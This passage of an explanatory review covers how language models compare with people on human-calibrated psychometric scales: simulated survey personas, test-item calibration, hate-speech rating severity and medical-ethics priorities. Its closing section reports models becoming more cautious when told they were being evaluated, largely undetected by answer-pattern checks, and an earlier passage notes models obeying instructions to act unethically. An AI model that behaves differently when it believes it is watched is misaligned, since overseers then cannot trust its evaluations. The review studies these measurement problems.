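The human data came from a 2025 national survey in South Korea, which asked people how well they could do tasks such as sending files or removing malware without help. It covered seven tasks on a computer and seven on a mobile device, each with four possible answers from "not at all" to "very much". Song and Hong used the answers of 6,245 adults to calibrate a separate Rasch scale for each kind of device.

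Song and Hong then drew 1,300 personas (written descriptions of fictional Koreans) to match the population's mix of age, education, region and sex. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered each question as each persona, one question at a time. The researchers scored these answers using the human item parameters.

| | Computer: people | Computer: personas | Mobile: people | Mobile: personas |
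|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (logits) | 0.31 | 2.72 | 1.21 | 2.07 |
| Standard deviation | 3.97 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Width of the middle half | 5.70 | 3.90 | 3.33 | 3.23 |
| Lowest answer to every question | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Highest answer to every question | 10.7% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 4.4% |

On the computer scale, the personas scored an average of 2.42 logits higher than people, and the standard deviation of their scores was 0.62 times that of people's scores. No personas scored at the low end of the human range. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% said they could do none of the computer tasks, but none of the 59 matching personas said this.

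On the mobile scale, the middle half of the personas was almost as spread out as the middle half of people, but the personas' standard deviation was only 0.73 times that of people, so most of the missing variation was at the ends of the distribution.

Song and Hong tried three preregistered changes to bring back the low end of the scores. They first removed the original prompt's instruction not to rely on stereotypes. Then they restored it and reversed the order of the four answers. Finally, they added facts about a real survey respondent with the same demographics, including which devices were in the home and whether the person had recently used the internet.

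| | Lowest answer, computer | Lowest answer, mobile |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| Original prompt | 0.18% | 0.30% |
| No instruction about stereotypes | 0.21% | 0.29% |
| Answers in reverse order | 0.40% | 0.34% |
| Added facts about access and use | 1.25% | 1.32% |

The added facts helped a little, but no persona gave the lowest answer throughout. Part of the problem was that the model gave the lowest answer much less often than people did, even when the description included a relevant fact. The descriptions of 25 personas said that the person hadn't used the internet in the past month. For these personas, the model answered "not really" to 75% of the computer questions and "not at all" to 17%. Among the 374 people who reported the same thing, 78% of answers were "not at all". More detailed descriptions may therefore not be enough.

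These differences could mislead a test developer. Someone who saw only the personas' answers would probably add harder questions and merge the two lowest categories, since almost no persona used the bottom one. In the unweighted human data, that merger would raise the share of people at the bottom of the computer scale from 13.7% to 25.8%. The scale also needs easier questions, which the personas' answers gave no reason to add.

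### A reliability statistic that misses the gap

A routine quality check wouldn't have caught the problem. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a test's items rank its respondents, with 1 as the maximum. For a test of k items it is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Alpha can be almost as high in one group as in another with more than twice the variance. On the computer scale, it was 0.965 for people and 0.944 for the personas, both excellent by the usual standards. Alpha depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of total scores. Among the personas, the item variances were 45% of the human ones and the variance of total scores was 41%. The ratio was therefore only slightly higher, about 0.190 compared with 0.173, which lowers alpha to about 0.945, close to the reported value.

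Other conventional thresholds can also be misleading. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models as respondents to psychological questionnaires in Lithuanian. One of their measures, Tucker's φ, compares how strongly each item reflects a trait in two groups, and researchers often treat values above 0.85 as showing that both groups have the same structure. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, ten models had values no higher than shuffling the items could produce by chance, including some values that passed the threshold. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that current models cannot simply replace human samples but can be useful for cheap pilot studies.

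Song and Hong tested only one model and used self-ratings rather than performance, so the gap may be a different size on a mathematics test.

### What 2.42 logits means here

The human standard deviation on the computer scale is 3.97, so the personas' lead puts the average persona at about the 73rd percentile of people, not the 99th. Individual personas vary around that point, and if both distributions were normal, a randomly chosen persona would outscore a randomly chosen person about 70% of the time.

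The human distribution isn't normal, however. Song and Hong simulated answers from a normal distribution that had the human mean and standard deviation. About 8.9% of the simulated people gave the lowest answer to every computer question, compared with 14.2% of real people. The real distribution has a cluster at the bottom, probably because many of these people don't use a computer. Another 10.7% are at the top, so a quarter of the sample has extreme scores whose exact positions depend on the scoring formula, as does part of the standard deviation of 3.97. Counting the people below 2.72 logits would give a better percentile than the normal curve.

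Departures from normality also occur in other datasets. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, fitted flexible distributions to 504 sets of test and questionnaire answers. The fitted distributions showed skew, heavy tails, flat stretches and occasionally several peaks. An analyst should therefore check the shape of the human distribution before using Φ, particularly for a score near either end.

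### The narrow range of a single model

Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, found an even narrower spread on an ability test. They gave six models 20 college algebra questions, 150 times each, without describing a student. American undergraduates recruited online had given at least 99 answers to each question. They calibrated a Rasch scale on the students' answers and placed the models' runs on it.

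| | Mean (logits) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Cohere Command R Plus | −0.40 | 0.34 |
| Gemini-Pro | −0.54 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | −1.81 | 0.44 |

Each model's distribution comes from repeated runs of the same model, so there is little reason to expect it to be as wide as a distribution of different people. With twenty Rasch items, the standard error of an ability estimate is at least 2/√20, or 0.45 logits. Chance alone would therefore spread the maximum likelihood estimates of 150 people with exactly the same ability by at least that much. Four of the six models had a smaller spread across their runs. The comparison is rough, because estimates that use a prior are less spread out.

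The Korean study found a similar pattern. Song and Hong generated answers for 200 personas three times, and scores for the same persona varied only about a third as much as the human Rasch model predicts. A language model given the same prompt tends to repeat its answers, whereas a person's answer to any one question is fairly unpredictable even when their ability is known.

Liu and colleagues combined the six models to get a wider range. They matched each of 50 students to the most similar machine run, counted how many matches came from each model, and drew new runs in those proportions. GPT-3.5 supplied 36% of the matches, Gemini-Pro 12%, Llama 3 and GPT-4 8% each, and Cohere's model 6%. The paper gives Llama 2's share as 3%, but the shares add up to 100% only if it was 30%.

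With 30%, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 1.02 logits, very close to the students' 0.98. But the mixture has only six distinct test takers, the six models, and differences between them account for nearly 80% of its variance, mainly because Llama 2 was so bad at algebra. The method also needs models that make mistakes. Today's strongest models would answer nearly all these questions correctly, so their scores would bunch at the top.

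The mixture was better at ranking questions than at measuring their difficulty. The table compares the difficulties estimated from each group with those estimated from all the students, including the 50 in the first two rows.

| Respondents | Rank correlation | Typical error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 50 students and 50 machine runs | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 100 machine runs | 0.86 | 1.78 |

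Adding machine runs to the student data improved the ranking of questions by difficulty but increased the error in the difficulty estimates, because the runs scored lower on average and made every question look harder. Linking the scales could remove a uniform shift like this. But a larger collection of models wouldn't necessarily supply the missing variety. Säuberli and colleagues found none of their 18 open models reliable enough to simulate test takers in a pilot.

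### Simulated students with skill profiles

In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Wenjie Zhou and colleagues got a wider spread by telling a model what each simulated student could and could not do. They used the 15 fraction problems that the 536 students had answered, and divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A student either has or lacks each skill, which gives 32 (2⁵) possible profiles.

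The prompt described one profile in words and asked the model, in the role of an experienced mathematics teacher, to predict the exact answers that student would write. Each of eight model configurations did this for 536 simulated students under three conditions:

- No profile: the model predicted the answers of a typical student.
- Uniform profiles: all 32 profiles were equally likely.
- Matched profiles: each profile was as common as it appeared to be among the real students.

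The researchers compared the ability distributions using the overlapping coefficient:

OVL = ∫ min(f(θ), g(θ)) dθ

Here f and g are the two density curves. The coefficient is the area that lies under both of them, so it is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. The table gives it for five of the configurations, along with the root mean square error of the item difficulties estimated from the simulated answers.

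| Model | Overlap: none | Overlap: uniform | Overlap: matched | Error: none | Error: uniform | Error: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 3.96 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning on | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 6.31 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 5.95 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 4.50 | 4.56 | 3.78 |
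| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 4.46 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

Uniform profiles increased the overlap for all eight configurations. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, they also raised the rank correlation between simulated and real item difficulties from 0.24 to 0.86. Without profiles, nearly every simulated student solved the same items, which made those items look far too easy, but adding profiles produced students who failed them.

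Matching the profiles to the real class further helped most configurations, but not DeepSeek. Its simulated students scored on average 2.8 points out of 15 too high for their profiles, and the matched condition gave a third of them all five skills. Qwen 3.5 27B's simulated students scored too low. Even those with all five skills reached only about the average ability of the real class, so no choice of profiles could have produced strong students.

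The uniform condition is more useful to test developers because it needs no data about real students. The matched condition used proportions from the same 536 students whose answers were being simulated, so it shows the most that knowing those proportions could help. It also requires some of the human data that simulation is supposed to replace.

The study used one short test from a narrow part of mathematics, and the researchers generated responses for each condition only once. The problems have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Profiles also restored only some of the variety of a real class. With uniform profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 patterns of right and wrong answers, up from five but about half the number from real students. Still, at 14 dollars or less per 100 simulated students, the method seems a reasonable way to screen new questions before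 trying them on people.

### Equal averages, different tails

The algebra results show why a comparison of averages isn't enough. GPT-4 and the students had the same mean, 0.00 logits. If we treat both distributions as normal, which is only approximate because the students' scores had two peaks, their shares at different levels are:

| Ability (logits) | Students | GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 2.1% | Practically none |
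| Below −1 | 15% | 0.06% |
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 39% | 89% |
| Above 1 | 15% | 0.06% |

If both groups take ten Rasch items of difficulty 0, each group answers each item correctly half the time, so their average scores and their pass rates on each item are the same. But about 2.8% of the students would get all ten wrong, compared with 0.2% of the runs. A developer who used the runs to estimate how many students would get every item wrong would greatly underestimate the number.

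Any single summary can hide a difference like this. The next table compares five of the machine distributions with their human groups. The first two overlaps are calculated from normal curves, and Wenjie Zhou and colleagues report the other three.

| Machine scores | Mean difference (human SDs) | SD ratio | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 runs, algebra | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Korean personas, computer skills | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
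| Qwen 3.5 122B, no profiles | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no profiles | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched profiles | 0.08 | 1.19 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 has the best mean, but its scores have only half the possible overlap with the students' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro without profiles has almost exactly the same standard deviation as the students, but its scores come from five answer patterns. If its scores and the students' scores were normally distributed with their actual means and standard deviations, the overlap would be about 0.7 rather than 0.52.

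Overlap is the best single number here because it responds to differences in average, spread and shape, but it doesn't show where the differences are. An overlap of 0.65 doesn't reveal that the Korean personas lack the one in seven people who answered "not at all" throughout. To find such gaps, researchers need tail rates, such as the share of each group below a chosen score or with the lowest possible score. The most useful cutoff depends on which students the test needs to represent realistically. It would be low for a screening test for struggling readers and high for a scholarship examination.

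The ratio of standard deviations also depends on the length of the test. Shorter tests have more measurement error, which can make a narrow machine distribution look much closer in spread to the human one than it is. Suppose true abilities have a standard deviation of 1 among people and 0.3 among simulated test takers, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The estimates then have standard deviations of 1.12 and 0.58, so the ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.52.

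### Calibrating items on an unusual set of models

An unusual distribution of ability among test takers can also distort the scale itself if their answers are used to calibrate the items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using 18,000 simulation conditions based on six popular AI benchmarks. Benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test takers than human examinations, and the AI models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. The researchers simulated answers under three item response models and compared four ways of estimating the parameters.

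The classical methods sometimes became impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed.

With a small set of models, each item's difficulty is estimated from very few informative answers. The two-parameter model has 28,084 item parameters on MMLU's 14,042 questions. If 100 models of similar ability take the test, the standard error of an item's difficulty under the Rasch model is at least 0.20 logits when half of them solve the item, and at least 0.71 when 98 do. Even with thousands of models, a question can fail to separate them at all, as happened with 121 of MMLU's 270 high-school mathematics questions in the calibration by Takayama and Shimizu.

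Even with many language models, clustered abilities make it hard to check the shape of an item's curve. If half the models are at −2 logits and half at 2, their answers fix only two points on each curve. A two-parameter curve can pass through any two points that rise with ability, so the data cannot show whether it has the right shape between them. A new model that falls in the gap still gets an ability estimate, but the estimate depends on that untested shape.

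A fixed human calibration avoids these problems, but linking a separate model calibration to a human scale does not. If ten shared items each have a standard error of 0.71 logits in the model calibration, and the errors are independent, the link has a standard error of about 0.22 logits. When human ability has a standard deviation of one logit, an error of that size moves a model at the human median by about nine percentile points.

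## Judgements and ethics on a human-calibrated scale

Researchers also place language models on human scales of judgement, such as how readily a model calls a comment hateful or how much weight it gives to a patient's wishes. A higher score is better on a mathematics test, but neither end of these scales is plainly better. A content moderator, for example, can remove too much or too little. A percentile can still show where a model stands among people, but not whether that position is a good one.

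### Too much and too little

The usual item response models assume that success becomes more likely as θ rises. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, drop that assumption for tendencies such as risk aversion. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A × logistic(a(θ − l)) × logistic(a(u − θ))

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of an "ideal band", a sets how steep the sides are, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. At either limit, the chance of success is about one half. If u goes to infinity, the formula becomes the two-parameter model, in which more of the trait never lowers the chance of success.

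One of their examples is a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the last. On their scale of risk aversion, the ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1.

An ideal band depends on the task, whereas a normative band, like those for school grades, depends on what people do. Suppose people averaged 1 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 1. A normative band covering scores within one standard deviation of that average would run from 0 to 2. A model at 1.5 would be inside the band even though it would choose badly more often than not. A model that scored −1 would be outside it, at the 2nd percentile of people, but would nearly always choose well.

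This works because the question has a best answer. On hate speech and medical ethics, people disagree about where the limits should be, so researchers usually compare models with a group of people instead.

### Separating the comment, the question and the rater

A hate speech rating depends on the comment, the question someone asks about it and the rater who answers. Two people can disagree about a comment simply because one has a higher bar for calling anything hateful. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, gives each of these influences its own number:

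log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability of a given answer, such as "strongly agree", and P_(k−1) is the probability of the answer just below it, such as "agree". θ now measures how hateful the comment is. δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater, and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach answer k. All four parameters are in logits.

Unexpectedly, a rater with high severity flags fewer comments, because they need more evidence before calling a comment hateful. For a yes-or-no question with δ and τ both at 0 and a comment with θ = 0.5, a rater with severity 0 says yes 62% of the time, compared with 73% at a severity of −0.5 and 50% at 0.5.

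The model lets an analyst compare raters who saw different comments, as the ordinary Rasch model does for people who took different tests. It also requires the same kind of measurement invariance, since it assumes that each rater is equally severe across all questions and comments.

### Nine models among 11,143 annotators

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used this model to compare language models with people. The human data came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 annotators labelled 50,070 social media comments. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, ranging in severity from its sentiment and respectfulness to whether it dehumanizes a group or calls for violence or genocide. One was directly about whether the comment is hate speech.

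Sachdeva and Boudol first estimated the comment scores and question difficulties from the human answers alone. They then gave nine language models 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. They kept the human-derived scores and difficulties fixed while estimating each model's severity and the steps between answers.

All nine models had a lower severity than the median human annotator, so they were more likely to label comments hateful. The table lists eight of them. The last column shows how often each would flag a comment that a rater with severity 0 flags half the time.

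| Model | Severity (logits) | Chance of flagging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |

To convert these severities into percentiles, we need to know how much human severities vary. If people's severities follow a normal curve around 0, a model at −0.49 is at the 31st percentile when their standard deviation is 1 logit and at the 16th when it is 0.5. Measurement error also widens the human distribution, because each annotator labelled only a small share of the comments.

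Sachdeva and Boudol then extended the comparison to 33 models and found a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability. More capable models flagged less, which brought them closer to the median person. Sachdeva and Boudol report the p-value as 0.0015 in their table of tests but as below 0.001 in the main text. Even 0.0015 is probably too small, because the test treats the models as independent and 25 of the 33 come from four companies. The correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models, or better judgement of nuance. If the trend has continued, the stronger models released since then could be at the human median or past it.

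### The same order, different thresholds

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a second scale from the models' answers alone, using 5,990 comments. The comment scores on this scale had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scores, so models and people largely agree on which comments are worse.

Models and humans agree less about what the most serious terms mean. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide are much further from the milder ones on the models' scale than on the human scale, so a comment has to be much more hateful before a model agrees that it calls for genocide. By contrast, models answered yes to the direct question about hate speech more readily than their overall severity predicts.

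Two comments show how people and the models differ. One uses profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. Another describes violence against disabled people. About 88% of both groups called it violent, but 75% of people called it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the most serious questions more literally than people do, but apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of a targeted group. They suspect safety training is the reason but didn't test this.

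So "readier to flag" is true only on average over the ten questions. A platform that removes whatever a model labels as hate speech would probably remove more than its human moderators, but it would probably remove less than they would if it removed only what the model labels as a call for genocide.

Severity also varied with the group a comment targets. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, it differed significantly from the model's overall severity. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The expected values come from human ratings, so these results can't show whether the models flag too many comments about Muslims or the annotators flagged too few.

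Question order also affected the models' ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the question about genocide first, the four least capable models became significantly less likely to flag text as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing an answer indicating more hate over the one next to it fell by nearly half.

### Moral tests with an average but no spread

Most comparisons of models with people on moral judgement tests use only the human average. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing with the average ratings people gave in an earlier study. The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious, with the largest gap on loyalty.

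*LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) has a similar table, with scores out of 100 and a "human baseline". Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 96.1 on care (baseline 95.2) and 85.2 on authority (baseline 87.3). Neither gap can be converted into a percentile without the spread of human scores.

Another test, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), puts the general public at zero. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds that one competitor beats another equal the difference between their strengths. The Rasch model has the same form, with an item in place of the second competitor. A language model's score shows whether it does better or worse than the public as a whole, but not what share of the public does better than it.

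*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes the conclusion that models could replace human participants, which some researchers drew from a reported correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's. As with item difficulties, a high correlation could also hide a uniform shift, such as a model rating every act more harshly than people do.

### Three physicians and fifty scenarios

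Medical ethics studies often compare models with individual professionals, but usually only a few. *Quantifying ethical response in LLMs for medicine* (Ebara, Kawazoe and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with three physicians on 50 branching clinical scenarios. According to Takayama and Shimizu, the study fitted a two-parameter item response model to right-or-wrong scores and a related model to graded ones. It estimated the item parameters from the physicians' and language models' answers together, treating repeated runs of each language model as simulated respondents.

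Three physicians are too few to place a model on a percentile scale, because it can only score above none, one, two or all of them, which gives 0, 33, 67 or 100. The range between their lowest and highest scores is no better as a standard, because if the three are a random sample, the next physician has a 50% chance of scoring outside it.

Treating repeated runs as respondents adds rows to the table without adding people. Suppose four models run 25 times each. The table then has 100 rows from models and three from physicians, so the scale mostly measures how the four models differ. If all three physicians choose the better-scored option in a scenario and every model run misses it, the pooled success rate is 3%. With everyone's ability at 0, that gives a difficulty of about 3.5 logits, so a choice that every physician got right would appear extremely hard on the scale.

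Another problem is that a high score means agreement with the people who scored the options. In an earlier paper by Ebara, Kawazoe and Seki on a corpus of 50 such scenarios, each option has scores on four ethical principles. A good physician facing a real dilemma might reject those scores, unlike the key to a mathematics test, which anyone can check. GPT-4 and Gemini scored significantly higher than random choice on all four principles, but they also complied with instructions to act unethically.

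How much physicians agree depends heavily on the cases. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), a panel judged 44 cases about patient autonomy. The physicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with each other almost as well, at 0.73, but their agreement with the physicians' consensus was only 0 to 0.32.

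Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, found that two physicians gave the same answer 55.9% of the time, a physician and a model 57.9%, and two models 76.8%. So models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. But a model can achieve that by always giving the most popular answer. If physicians split 70–30 on a question, two of them agree 58% of the time, while the majority answer matches a physician 70% of the time. Agreement rates therefore don't show that a model has the variety of views that physicians have.

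### Twelve models and twenty-five physicians

With a larger panel, researchers can test whether a model falls within the range of human disagreement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them.

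For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promotes or violates four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They used logistic regression to estimate the weight each physician or model gives to each value, and converted the weights into shares that add to 100%. Finally, they measured how far each model's shares were from those of the pooled physicians. They called a model an outlier if it was further away than 95% of individual physicians.

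Eight of the 12 models were within that limit. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians. If the models had been drawn at random from the same population as the physicians, fewer than one would fall outside the limit on average.

The limit is rough, partly because fifty choices don't measure one person's priorities precisely. Chandak and colleagues could not rule out equal weights on the four values for 14 of the 25 physicians. Some of the spread between physicians is therefore measurement error, which widens the human range. The panel was also a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals. When other physicians relabelled the values in each case, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The ranking of the models by distance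 from the panel was more stable.

Individual models did not reproduce the physicians' disagreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians supported the same option. Yet when the researchers asked each model about each case ten times, 11 of the 12 gave the same answer every time in at least half of the cases. They were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians.

### A safety scale without people

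The largest item response study of safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), has no human reference. It calibrated 5,067 questions from eight benchmarks on the answers of up to 192 language models. As on other scales built on models alone, θ shows only where a model stands among other models. The average model would score about 0 even if every model in the sample were reckless by human standards.

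The study also shows why a single safety score would be hard to interpret even with human data. One factor explains only 47% of the differences between models' benchmark abilities, while three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77%. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more requests of every kind scores higher on the first two and lower on the third.

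Researchers could add people to the truthfulness comparison, since people can answer the same questions. It's less clear what a human norm for refusal would be. Few people regularly answer strangers' requests for dangerous instructions, and those who do similar work, such as pharmacists or librarians, follow professional rules. Researchers would have to choose one of these groups, and that choice would largely determine what counts as normal.

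### From typical conduct to acceptable conduct

People might use a human scale of judgement to argue that any model within the human range is acceptable. They might reason that we already let physicians and moderators with different views make these decisions, so a model that decides as one of them would is no worse than what we have.

The argument is strongest when the indefensible options have already been removed. In Chandak and colleagues' study, physicians rejected 60 of the 110 cases they reviewed, partly to ensure that both options were clinically plausible. If a model's priorities match those of some physicians on the remaining cases, at least some professionals would defend its choices. Without such filtering, being within the human range is much weaker evidence.

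One reason is that the median person may be wrong. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. If care depends that much on what local physicians believe, typical practice isn't necessarily good practice. A model that corrected a common mistake would move away from the human median and might leave the human range.

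The range also includes people who do harm. Suppose the 10% of moderators at one end of the severity scale ignore threats against a minority. A band covering the middle 95% of moderators excludes only the last 2.5% at that end, so three-quarters of those who ignore threats would be inside it. Employers and professional bodies discipline some conduct even when it is common among their members, and a band based only on frequency doesn't account for this.

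A difference in severity that is harmless between individual moderators matters more when one model makes all the decisions, because lenient and strict moderators partly offset each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's severity of −0.26 is small, raising an even chance of flagging a comment to 56%. A moderator with that severity would flag about 650 more of 10,000 borderline comments than one with severity 0, and a model judging a million would flag about 65,000 more.

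The same applies to medical advice. If physicians split 60–40 on a treatment, a thousand patients with different physicians will get both recommendations, and any of them can ask for a second opinion. If they all consult one model that always gives the majority answer, none of them hears the minority recommendation. Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the 12 models and the physicians in how diverse their priorities were, but that diversity doesn't help a patient whose hospital has installed only one model. The researchers suggest consulting several models, but note that someone would still have to choose them and decide how to combine their answers.

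### Using a human band as an alarm

A human band is more useful for finding departures that need an explanation, such as the low weight that four models gave to autonomy. Before using one of these models with patients, a hospital would want to read the cases in which the model overrode the patient's wishes. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the panel after physicians relabelled the cases, so the labels alone probably don't explain their results.

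Used this way, the band doesn't have to define good judgement. A model outside it may be biased, may have read the question differently from people, or may be right where most people are wrong. The gap on the genocide question in the hate speech study seems to come from a different reading of the question. The models' literal reading is arguably the better one, since calling for violence against a few people isn't calling for genocide.

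Comparing a model with people won't reveal mistakes that they share. It can also miss differences that cancel out in an average, so an analyst should check separate questions and groups as well as the overall score. For example, a model could match the median human severity overall and still be far stricter about comments on one religion than on another.

A model's own past answers can be a better baseline than other test takers for detecting a change in that model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which raised their estimated ability (θ) on a refusal benchmark by a median of 1.69 logits. A check for unusual answer patterns caught only 35% of these runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a different θ. Comparing the model's θ on a 40-question test with its earlier θ caught 84%.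 A human band would also miss the change if both values of θ were inside it.
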